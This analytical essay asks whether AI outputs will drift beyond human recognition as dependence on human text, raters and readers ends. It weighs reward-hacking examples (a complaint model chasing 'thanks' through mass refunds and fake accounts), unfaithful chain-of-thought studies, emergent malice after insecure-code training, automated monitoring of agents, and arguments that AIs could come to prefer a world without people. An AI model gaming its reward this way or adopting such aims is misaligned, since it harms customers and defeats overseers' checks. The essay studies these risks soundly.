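# Would AI outputs stop being recognisable to humans once AI no longer needs us?

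## What the claim says and how AI outputs are selected

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text one small piece at a time. Developers first train them on an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and then adjust them through further training that favours some outputs over others. The finished models mostly write for people, answering questions, drafting emails and producing code for programmers to review. So people write most of the training text, do much of the correcting and read the results, and the output reads more or less like something a person could have written.

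The claim at issue is that this resemblance is a side effect of the dependence and will go when the dependence goes. Set out as an argument, it runs:

1. AI outputs look human because training and use reward outputs that look human.
2. That reward will lapse as AI systems come to do without human text, human judges and human readers.
3. Whatever replaces it will not favour human-like outputs.
4. Outputs will therefore drift beyond what people can recognise, and this will be dangerous.

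The first premise has to mean that AI outputs look human only because they are rewarded for it. If they also look human for another reason, such as the subject matter pushing any competent solver towards similar solutions, then losing that reward need not change much. On a weak reading of the premise about the replacement, the new reward doesn't depend on whether people can follow the output, while on a strong reading it favours outputs that people can't follow. The weak reading is much easier to believe, but the arithmetic below suggests that on its own it would change outputs very little. The conclusion also conflates unreadable outputs with harmful ones, though an output can be unreadable and harmless.

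### What would count as unrecognisable

An output is human-recognisable if a competent human can work out its meaning or purpose with time and ordinary tools. Compiled machine code looks like noise, but it meets this low bar because an engineer can find out what it does with a disassembler (a program that turns machine code back into readable instructions). A message between two programs would fail if neither people nor their tools could decipher it.

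Outputs can diverge from human ones in form, method or aim. Divergence in form means that people can't read the output. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, moved somewhat in this direction when it mixed languages in its reasoning. Divergence in method means reaching a familiar end by an unfamiliar route. A bridge might carry traffic, for example, but have a shape no engineer would have drawn or can fully explain. Divergence in aim means serving an end no human would choose. A warehouse system might spend its budget stacking pallets around a faulty sensor because this raises the sensor's reading, and still write its purchase orders in flawless English. We therefore can't infer a system's aim from fluent text, or infer a strange aim from an odd-looking proof of a theorem people care about.

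AI's dependence on people also has separate parts, which could end at different times. AI systems imitate human examples, such as textbooks and forum posts, learn from human feedback, such as a rater's choice of the better of two replies, and write for human readers, such as a customer who has to understand an email. The program AlphaGo Zero learnt the board game Go by self-play (playing against itself) and used no human examples, though people had still fixed the rules. Readers matter separately because a language is a convention, a choice that works only because the other party makes the matching choice, like driving on the left. A writer whose readers all know English has a reason to keep using it even if nobody is grading the prose.

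### What each stage of training selects for

In pretraining, the first stage, the model sees a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more likely. Over a vast amount of text, this selects for likely human text, which may be false or unpleasant. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that language models pick up offensiveness, social bias and dishonesty from their data. They also pick up personas, which are characters learnt from human writing that a model can enact. Most important for this question, a pretrained model gives every possible output some probability, but ordinary sentences get nearly all of it and gibberish gets almost none.

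Later stages mostly use reinforcement learning (RL), training that makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model. Korbak and colleagues describe how developers first train this model to predict which of two texts a person will prefer, and then tune the language model to score well with it. This selects for what the reward model predicts raters will approve of, which can differ from what they actually approve of. Raters also often disagree with one another. In two early RLHF projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, pairs of annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time. Still, a rater who can't follow a reply will seldom prefer it to one they can, so human feedback favours readable text, at least in whatever part of the output the rater sees.

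Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with an automatic check of the final answer. It suits mathematics and programming, where a program can test whether a result is right. Models trained this way usually write a chain of thought, which is text they produce for themselves, before they answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) stress in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that the reward depends only on the answer. A correct answer earns the same score whether the chain of thought is clear, muddled or in no known language.

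Yu and colleagues also measured the effects of this indifference. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle. To test whether the reasoning affected the model's answer, they cut it off at successive points and checked whether the answer changed. To test whether a second model could use the reasoning, they deleted the answer from it, asked the second model to find the answer from what remained, and compared the result with the one it gave when it also had the question. During training, the reasoning's influence on the answer fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and its usefulness to the second model fell on 17. On a matrix-manipulation task, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank into vague plans that skipped the steps. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. A small amount of training on good worked solutions beforehand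 also raised both.

This shows that a readable chain of thought need not be where the answer comes from. It doesn't show divergence in form, because vague English is still English. Legibility, meaning whether a reader can follow a text, is separate from whether the text describes the computation that produced the answer.

There is also some evidence that RLVR works mainly by choosing among things the pretrained model could already do. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) drew 256 solutions per problem from several open models and grouped similar ones. On a 2024 mathematics competition, a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters produced about 88 distinct wrong lines of reasoning per problem and 4.4 distinct right ones. After RL, a model built on it produced about 46 wrong and 3.3 right. New correct lines of reasoning came from training the model to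 imitate solutions written by a stronger model. These are small models, up to 14 billion parameters, and the pattern could weaken in much longer training runs. Within those limits, the result means that even when the reward no longer favours human-like text, the model can still be choosing among options it learned from human text.

### The penalty for leaving human text behind

Developers often tie the model down more directly. They keep a frozen copy from before the RL stage, the reference model, and charge the model being trained for moving away from it. Write π(y) for the probability that the model now gives to an output y, π_ref(y) for the probability the reference model gives it, and r(y) for the reward. Training then aims to maximise

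E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward over the model's own outputs. The second is the KL penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the same outputs. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained model gives more probability to outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. In Korbak and colleagues' reading, the number β sets how much extra reward justifies a departure of a given size. The same formula covers RLHF and RLVR. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that they differ only in where the reward comes from.

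The best possible answer to this trade-off has a simple form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, put the reward inside the logarithm. The objective becomes −β times the average of log(π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β))), which is the same thing as β·log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. A KL divergence can't go below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum is at π = π*. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. For a model whose reference has learnt from human text, the prior is, roughly, "write what a person would write".

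Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Suppose a is an unreadable output, b is a readable one, and a starts a billion times less likely than b. RLVR scores commonly run from 0 for a wrong answer to 1 for a right one, so a gap of one unit means the unreadable output is right and the readable one is wrong.

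| Extra reward for the unreadable output | β | Factor by which its odds grow | Unreadable to readable at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | about 22,000 | about 2 to 100,000 |
| 1 | 0.01 | about 3 × 10^43 | about 3 × 10^34 to 1 |
| 0 | any value above zero | 1 | 1 to 1,000,000,000 |

With β at 0.1, the unreadable output stays rare. At 0.01, it replaces readable output completely. The crossing point is near 0.048, and developers use values on both sides of it. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports experiments with values from 0.001 to 0.3. Developers also have a reason to choose low values. On one of that paper's mathematical tasks, the model trained with the strongest penalty found at least one correct solution in eight attempts only 21% of the time, compared with 82% for a method that rehearsed earlier correct solutions instead. On a meal-planning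 task, the same penalty did not hurt performance.

Only the bottom row bears on the weak reading of the claim. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that when two outputs earn the same reward, which is common in RLVR, training to the optimum leaves their relative odds exactly as they were in the reference model. Lowering β doesn't help the rarer one. The paper focuses on lost variety, but the same result implies that unreadable text gains no advantage when the reward merely stops depending on readability. If outputs drift anyway, the drift has another cause.

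If unreadable reasoning is correct more often, training could favour it, but by less than one might expect. Suppose half of the readable attempts at a problem are correct and all of the unreadable ones are. With a very small β, the wrong readable attempts disappear, but the correct readable ones are still vastly more common than the unreadable ones, whose odds rise only from one in a billion to two in a billion. Unreadable reasoning would be more common at the optimum only if correct readable solutions were even rarer in the reference model than correct unreadable ones. That is implausible on easy problems, but at least possible on problems that hardly any human-style reasoning solves, which are the ones developers most want solved.

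Developers can also loosen the tie without changing β, by resetting the reference. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) analyses a scheme in which each round of training uses the previous round's result as its new reference, so the exponential factors from successive rounds multiply together. With β at 0.1 and a one-unit reward advantage, the unreadable output in the example is still very rare after one round, about half as likely as the readable one after two, and about ten thousand times as likely after three. Outputs with equal rewards keep their original proportions regardless of the number of rounds.

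All of this describes the optimum, which real training only approaches. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that practical algorithms optimise approximations of the objective. These algorithms also learn from outputs the model produces, and an output with odds of one in a billion will probably never be produced, so it can't be rewarded. A model is therefore more likely to leave ordinary language in small steps, each only slightly odd given the last, than in a single leap. Researchers call this gradual movement language drift.

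Some RLVR recipes drop the penalty altogether, which is different from making β very small. As β approaches zero, equally rewarded outputs keep the relative proportions they have in the reference model. When β is exactly zero, the reference model is no longer part of the objective, and any mixture of top-scoring outputs scores equally well. Human text then influences the outputs only through the model's starting weights and the outputs those weights make it likely to sample during training. This influence is probably weaker, but not negligible.

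Removing the KL penalty also removes the main check on RL's tendency to concentrate on a few outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this tendency to reward maximisation itself, which the KL term only counteracts. Korbak and colleagues list language tasks, from translation to story-writing, in which maximising reward made text less fluent and more repetitive, so a reward doesn't automatically preserve fluency. It is doubtful that such text counts as alien, since the one high-reward sentence a model keeps producing may be perfectly clear.

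### How far people have already stepped back

The premise that human involvement will end is partly a forecast, but there are now some figures on current human involvement at one leading company. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By its count, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* puts the February share at under 1%. "Leads" is a level on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, meaning that the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, is at the level of collaboration or above. Anthropic found no area of the work in which Claude was fully autonomous.

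The number deserves some caution. Anthropic derived it from internal records such as Slack messages, and the company concedes that no standard method exists and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to non-public data. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models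 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Even taken at face value, the 26% measures who does the work of building AI, not how much human text or how many human judgements go into training. A model that runs an experiment under a supervisor still has to write something the supervisor can read. But in June 2026 The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that people's capacity to review code had become the bottleneck at the company. By August about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automated monitor screens each action before it happens, and that a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. Staff presumably read plenty of agents' work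 as part of their jobs, but most of what passes through the monitoring system is reviewed only by machines.

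## The case that outputs will become alien

The best arguments for the claim come from people who want very different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want AI development stopped, and argue that we can infer little about an AI's aims from human-looking behaviour. David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading reinforcement learning researchers, expect AI to stop reasoning in human terms and would welcome it. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their colleagues worry that economies, cultures and states serve people only as long as those systems need people. None of them defends exactly the four premises set out earlier, so anyone who wants the full case has to assemble it. A good argument about an AI's aims may not show that its writing will become unreadable.

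### What training leaves undecided

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill us all. The book includes a story about a fictional AI called Sable. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, a page on the book's website, argues that training an AI to be effective gives it tendencies that look from the outside like wanting things. It argues that these wants will be weird and at least slightly different from what anyone intended, and that the small differences will be enough to make the AI prefer a world without people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disputes the step from strange wants to catastrophe. Whether the wants would be strange is a separate question, which directly affects whether we would recognise an AI's aims.

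The argument that AIs will want strange things starts from the fact that developers can reward behaviour but can't write in a motive, or reliably tell afterwards what motives a model has. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* compares this to predicting a person's behaviour from the letters of their DNA, and adds that engineers know even less about how a model's billions of weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) relate to its behaviour.

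Many different motives can therefore fit the same training record. Suppose a company trains a model to handle complaints and scores each conversation by whether the customer leaves satisfied. One version of the model might aim to fix the customer's problem, and another to have conversations end in "thanks". As long as the model can only write replies, fixing the problem is the surest way to get thanked, so both versions earn the same scores and training can't separate them. If the company then lets the model issue refunds and open accounts, the version that aims for thanks can get them by refunding every customer, or by opening a thousand accounts and using them to send itself thanks.

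Yudkowsky and Soares think that something like this has already happened to us. Our ancestors who enjoyed sweet and fatty food ate more of the food that kept them alive, and so left more descendants. Natural selection gave us that enjoyment rather than a wish to spread our genes, and the difference hardly mattered while sweetness came mostly from fruit and honey. Then chemists made sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy, and people bought it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a small gap between what people pursued and what evolution favoured became a big one once technology improved, and that he expects AI's present helpfulness to break down in a similar way. When the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases the argument in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he stresses that it would have been very hard to predict ice cream, sucralose or sex with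 contraception from knowing how selection shaped us.

The analogy between natural selection and AI training has a weak point. Natural selection couldn't have made early humans care about genetic fitness, because no early human had the concept. It had to work through things their brains already registered, such as taste. But by the time developers start rewarding honesty, pretraining has given a language model a detailed working knowledge of what people mean by "honest", so the reward can strengthen something close to the intended target. Animal breeding is arguably a better comparison, since a breeder has a goal, watches for unwanted traits and can select against them. People have bred dogs for friendliness quite successfully. But Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about AIs gaining a range of options that their developers couldn't imagine, which has never happened with dogs.

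*If AIs are trained on human data* accepts that such training makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, "but this doesn't help much". It compares the improvement to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, with typos corrected, instead of the works of Shakespeare. Their chances improve astronomically but are still hopeless. The paper says human concepts may well become mixed into an AI's drives, but most ways of caring about something people care about still end badly, because caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target.

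This reply works much better for safety than for recognisability. The model that pursues thanks has gone wrong, but any manager would understand its aim, because some employees probably do the same. Flattery and chasing a score are also familiar human failings. Training that starts from human concepts could fail to produce any good aim and still produce a recognisable bad one. To predict whether outputs will become alien, we need to know how likely training is to produce recognisable aims, including bad ones. With a model that has read most of what people have put online, recognisable aims seem much more likely than good ones.

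### The actress and the drunks

Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that learning to predict human writing makes a model human-like inside. In *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, they imagine an excellent actress who has to learn to predict every drunk in a particular bar, each as an individual. She would become good at acting drunk without becoming drunk. Being drunk would ruin her work, because she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol, so anyone who kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would adjust it away from drunkenness. A language model similarly has to predict many different writers, and the machinery for that is different from the machinery for being any one of them.

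They argue that a network that starts out nothing like a human mind lacks a shortcut people often use to predict each other, which is to put themselves in the other person's place. Someone guessing what an angry Alice will do, for example, may let themselves feel a little of her anger. On their account, this works because people share the same basic brain structure, so each of us can use our own brain as a template for someone else's. For the same reason, they don't expect much from raising an AI like a child. In *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?*, they argue that lessons in kindness work on children because human brains are predisposed to respond to them, and that even people are hard to reshape, as the Soviet Union found when it tried to create a perfectly selfless "New Soviet Man".

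All this is a good reason not to infer kindness from kind words, but it's less clear what it implies about outputs. An actress had tastes and plans of her own before she took the part, so it makes sense to ask what she'll do when the play ends. A network has no such earlier life. Whatever lies behind the part it plays came from training, and most of the early training was on human text. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly answer that machinery for predicting people needn't resemble people. But we still don't know what that machinery would produce if nobody asked it to play a part, or whether it would ever stop playing one.

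They also acknowledge that companies now deliberately train models to behave like humans, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the actress comes to resemble her role. That seems right if the question is whether to trust her. If the question is whether her words will stay recognisable, they bear at least part of the burden themselves, because an actress who never stopped performing would pass any test of recognisability we could set.

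### Doing the same work another way

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could get the benefits of a useful human trait without having the trait. Any capable mind has to find things out, for example, but it needn't enjoy doing so. It could instead estimate the value of information, meaning how much better its decisions would turn out, on average, if it knew the thing in question. Suppose a discoloured patch of ground has a 2% chance of hiding something worth 100 units. Digging is then worth 2 units on average, so a system that calculates this will dig if the effort uses up 1 unit and walk on if it uses up 3. A curious person might dig either way. Yudkowsky and Soares think calculation is the most likely method for a superintelligence, though not a certain one, and they expect the same to hold for boredom, friendship and most of the rest of human psychology.

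If this argument is right, AI's methods will diverge from ours, but much of the divergence won't show in what it does. When investigating something takes little effort, a curious person and an AI that calculates the likely benefit will both do it. We would notice the difference mainly in what the AI doesn't do, such as solving puzzles for their own sake.

The same page has a better example of an alien aim: an AI that wants 200 different things, none of them human-like. It cares about symmetry, but not in a particularly human sense. It also cares about code that uses memory elegantly, because saving memory served some other goal earlier in training and the habit outlasted that goal. It adds all 200 up into a score and does whatever scores best. The page says explicitly that this design isn't a prediction, but it shows how training could leave behind aims that nobody chose and that have no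 ordinary name.

Even then, a strange purpose can be easy to recognise. Another of Yudkowsky and Soares's imagined AIs wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes, which no human would choose to do but anyone would recognise as its goal. The AI with 200 wants would be harder to understand, because a single action might serve thirty of them a little and an observer would see only the result. This example is probably their best support for the claim that AI outputs could have purposes people can't work out. It assumes that a system has many drives without human counterparts at once, which is a stronger assumption than that its drives differ slightly from human ones.

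### Why a machine would leave human language

None of this gives a system a reason to write in a way that people can't follow. As the earlier arithmetic showed, removing readability from the reward doesn't change the odds of unreadable text. Outputs will become alien in form only if something favours unreadable text, and the obvious candidate is efficiency.

Human language suits human limits. We speak a few words a second, keep only a handful of things in mind at once and repeat ourselves because listeners miss things. Machines have different limits. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits of information (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6), while the internal state behind it might consist of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 65,000 bits. A model that passed its state along directly could in principle carry nearly 4,000 times as much information from one step to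 the next as one that passed along only a token. The practical advantage would be smaller, because much of that capacity may go unused and current models already keep some internal results from earlier steps.

Silver and Sutton (2025) make the argument more generally in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They accept that a language model that writes notes to itself and reads them back can in principle carry out any computation, but they think it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium for this. They expect systems that learn from experience to find better ones, which might use continuous quantities or new kinds of symbols.

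Silver and Sutton also argue that a system that learns from human raters can't discover strategies the raters fail to appreciate, because they will mark those strategies down. A system that learns from human thought also picks up human mistakes. They suggest that an AI trained this way 5,000 years ago might have explained the physical world through spirits, and one trained 300 years ago might have reasoned in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by testing ideas against the world. Silver and Sutton want AI to do the same, using "grounded rewards", which are based on measured consequences instead of an expert's judgement in advance. For example, an AI language tutor might learn from its students' exam results, and an AI that designs materials might learn from measurements of tensile strength.

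This strengthens the premise that reliance on people will end. If Silver and Sutton are right that human text and human judges limit performance, developers will have a reason to use less of both, which would reduce that reliance more than neglect alone would.

Their history, however, suggests that the language of AI outputs would stay readable. Physicists replaced Newton's mechanics with quantum mechanics in papers that other physicists could read, using new mathematics where ordinary words weren't enough. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, an essay on a personal blog, argues that language can carry new observations and disagreements as well as old answers, so moving beyond human knowledge doesn't require moving beyond language. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind and one of Silver and Sutton's main examples, fits this argument too. It started with about 100,000 formal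 proofs by human mathematicians and generated about 100 million more by trial and error. Silver and Sutton say it learned to prove theorems in a manner quite different from ours. But it worked with a formal proving system whose rules people had designed, so although its method differed, people could still check the result with ordinary tools.

We can estimate how strongly training would have to favour efficiency to make unreadable outputs common. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an unreadable output starts out a billion times less likely than a readable one. Both are correct, but the unreadable one earns a bonus of 0.1 for being shorter. If β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.01, the odds of the unreadable output grow about 22,000-fold and it stays rare. If β is 0.004, they grow about 70 billion-fold, and the unreadable output ends up about 70 times as common as the readable one.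 A modest bonus for brevity could therefore make unreadable outputs common, whereas a reward that is merely indifferent to readability would leave them rare.

But a model can be brief and still readable. It can drop articles, abbreviate and use standard notation, and these habits are far more common in human text than any private code. A private code would have to improve on this clipped English rather than on full English, so the extra reward for using one would be smaller. I also expect clipped English to come first in training, though some models' odd reasoning transcripts may turn out to be a step beyond it.

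Silver and Sutton write that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret, and that agents acting alone for long periods will give people fewer chances to intervene. They also see some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it was distressing people and change its behaviour. Users' feedback could correct a bad reward before, in their example, the agent used up the Earth's resources on paperclips. Experiments in the physical world also take time, which might slow an AI's improvement of itself. Much of this depends on the system continuing to respond to human reactions, so they aren't describing a future in which AI has no use for people. They suggest that a small amount of human guidance could steer a large amount of independent learning, but *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that they don't explain how this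 would work.

### The companies trying to do without human data

Both men have since founded companies around these ideas. Silver left Google DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, and has since hired several of Silver's former colleagues. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes a system with no pretraining and no human data, in which agents develop "non-human strategies for reasoning". Sequoia is an investor, so this is partly a sales pitch, but it's also a very direct commitment to removing human examples.

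In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel. He says it provided an amazing shortcut, but systems that learn for themselves could keep learning without limit. He argues that a language model released into a world where people believed the Earth was flat would keep believing it, however much it improved its own code, unless it could interact with the real world. He plans to put agents into simulations where they can learn to achieve goals and collaborate. He thinks this will help with safety because developers can watch how the agents treat others, including less intelligent ones.

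Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes their goal as building agents that learn continually from their own experience "rather than from us". Sutton and Javed also hold that the world is massively more complex than any simulator. That doesn't rule out Silver's plan, but it suggests that Silver and Sutton, who wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience* together, may disagree about where the experience should come from.

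The funding is evidence that serious people expect this to work, but they may be wrong. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that some researchers at DeepMind and many at Anthropic and OpenAI still think language models can go a long way. Language models begin with human text, so the most capable systems could keep that starting point for years, even if people do less and less of the correcting.

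If Ineffable succeeds, though, the argument about reference models no longer applies, because a system that has never read a human sentence has no prior in favour of human sentences. Agents that talked only to each other in a simulation would have no reason to invent English. Someone would have to teach them to communicate with us, and presumably someone would, because a company can't easily sell discoveries that its customers can't understand.

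### When institutions no longer need people

That last safeguard depends on customers being people with money. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what happens if this changes. They argue that people keep large institutions working roughly in their favour partly through explicit control, such as voting or boycotting a company, and partly through implicit control, which people have because institutions can't function without human labour and thought. They also argue that we tend to overlook implicit control because we have never seen a society without it.

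The clearest case Kulveit and colleagues give is the economy. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and payments for labour around 60%. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and can pay for it because they earn wages too. If AI does the work more cheaply, by default the wages stop, and businesses that cater to people lose customers with money to spend. AI systems or the firms running them might then account for more and more of the demand. In the extreme case, Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that thrives by the usual measures while performing "human-incomprehensible calculations directed toward human-irrelevant goals". This could happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

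An economist might reply that people have feared this before. Kulveit and colleagues themselves report that labour's share of US GDP has stayed remarkably stable for over a century, despite extensive automation. They answer that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI could compete across nearly all mental work. Their argument gives a reason to think the old pattern might fail, but doesn't show that it has.

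The other objection is that people will still want things made for people. Kulveit and colleagues accept much of this. In their milder scenario, people stay well off through capital ownership, government redistribution or a basic income, and AI produces most entertainment and educational material, "albeit still oriented toward human consumption". As long as people have money, someone can profit by making things they can read and enjoy.

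But consumer demand only keeps the final product recognisable. Someone buying a chair needs to recognise it as a chair, but doesn't need to follow the messages between the timber supplier's system and the shipping company's, and won't pay extra to be able to. If outputs do become unreadable, I expect it to happen first in these intermediate steps, where no customer would notice and only auditors and regulators would have reason to complain.

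Culture has always needed human minds to spread, so songs, stories and beliefs have had to offer people something, even if only a pleasant illusion. Once AI systems also create, choose and pass on cultural works, the works that spread may be those that AI can easily understand and transmit. The paper's early example is Sydney, the volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the resulting text entered later training data. Unrelated models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, will now adopt a Sydney-like manner after a few lines of prompting. So a cultural pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily. But Sydney wrote in plain English and first spread because people found it fascinating, so it is poor evidence that culture shaped by AI will become illegible.

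The institutional argument may be strongest for law. States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues cite states funded by oil revenue as examples of how governments can become less responsive when they need their citizens less. If AI systems come to draft and interpret most legislation, they might produce rules that suit machines better than human readers. Citizens would then have to obey laws they couldn't understand without an AI. A legislature could require statutes that an ordinary lawyer can follow, and voters would have good reason to demand this. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that we can rely on such pressure, because the changes that made the law harder to read would also have weakened voters' influence over the legislature.

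## The case that outputs will stay recognisably human

People who expect AI outputs to stay recognisable mostly base this on how language models are trained, rather than on demands from customers or voters. They argue that the models pick up human habits so early in training, and build so much on them, that the habits will outlast the pressures that produced them. The argument doesn't cover a system that would never read human text, such as the one Ineffable Intelligence is planning.

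### Why training tends to stay close to home

Even without a KL penalty, RL can only strengthen outputs that a model produces, and a newly pretrained model writes mostly ordinary language. But when several kinds of output earn the top score, the reward alone doesn't determine how often the trained model will produce each kind.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that training tends to end up with a mixture of answers close to the starting model's. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in plain English 30% of the time, correctly in a terse shorthand 10% of the time, and wrongly 60% of the time. An automatic check rewards any correct answer. The model could reach perfect accuracy by dropping the wrong answers and keeping the rest in proportion, which gives 75% plain English and 25% shorthand. The KL divergence from the starting model is then −ln 0.4, or about 0.92,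 compared with −ln 0.3, about 1.20, for only plain English and −ln 0.1, about 2.30, for only shorthand.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no perfectly accurate mixture is closer than the proportional one. They also prove that policy gradient methods, a standard family of RL algorithms, move toward the closest perfectly accurate solution the model can represent, but only under simplifying assumptions. For example, rewards must be binary (right or wrong), and the set of models that training can reach must be convex (roughly, it must include any blend of two of its members). Neural networks don't generally meet the convexity condition.

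To test the idea, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on maths problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained a larger robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task they compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a fixed set of answers. The RL runs rewarded only success and had no explicit KL penalty. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and measured forgetting, the drop in performance on unrelated tasks. Among models that had learnt a new task equally well, those trained with RL had kept nearly all their old abilities, while the fine-tuned ones had lost a good deal, especially after training on maths.

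A toy experiment helped to explain the difference. A small network had to label pictures of even digits with any even digit and pictures of odd digits with any odd digit. Many different sets of labels were therefore correct, including ones that called an eight a "two". How far the network moved from its starting point on this task, measured by KL divergence, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which set of correct labels was closest to what the network already did, and trained it to imitate those. It forgot even less than under RL, so RL's advantage seems to come from staying close to the starting point, and imitation can match it if someone picks the right examples. On the chemistry task, two methods that learnt from the model's own fresh outputs stayed closer to the starting point than two that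 learnt from fixed data.

This is good evidence that dropping the KL penalty doesn't by itself make a model drift far from its original behaviour. It's weaker evidence that outputs will stay readable, because a model could keep its old test scores while its reasoning became hard to follow. Shenfeld and colleagues also say that the behaviour of the largest models remains unknown, and they didn't study the popular RL methods that learn from slightly outdated outputs.

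Even the closest perfect solution is far from the starting model on problems that model can hardly ever solve. The proportional solution's distance from the start is −ln of the model's original success rate, which is about 0.92 when the model succeeds 40% of the time, 4.6 at 1% and 20.7 at one in a billion. Developers also train models on many tasks in succession, and short moves can add up. RL's bias toward nearby solutions should slow a model's departure from human language, but longer training on harder problems could still move it far from that language.

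### Characters learnt from people

A model could stay statistically close to its starting point and still have strange aims. The persona view addresses those aims more directly. A pretrained model can continue almost any document, from a recipe to an argument on a web forum. To make a chatbot, developers had such models continue dialogues between a user and an AI assistant, a character the models had read almost nothing about. The blogger nostalgebraist (2025) argues in *the void* that developers left this character badly underspecified, and that models filled in the rest partly from what people wrote about AI. According to *LLMs roleplay characters*, most companies decided how the assistant should behave (cheerful, helpful, never embarrassing to the company) and left the model to infer what kind of person behaves that way. Models apparently inferred a person who always talks in a customer-service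 voice.

Three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), develop this idea into a theory that makes predictions. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training (everything after pretraining) mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, when developers reward a reply, the model learns what sort of character would have given it.

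Some surprising experiments fit this well. A model trained to write insecure code also produced statements about wanting to harm people. This wider malice didn't appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same in both cases, but adding security holes unasked suggests a malicious writer, whereas writing them on request could serve an innocent purpose such as teaching a class. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, also gave the number of US states as 38, as a nineteenth-century writer might. If training merely attached behaviours to an unfamiliar mechanism, we would have no particular reason to expect them to generalise in ways that match human character.

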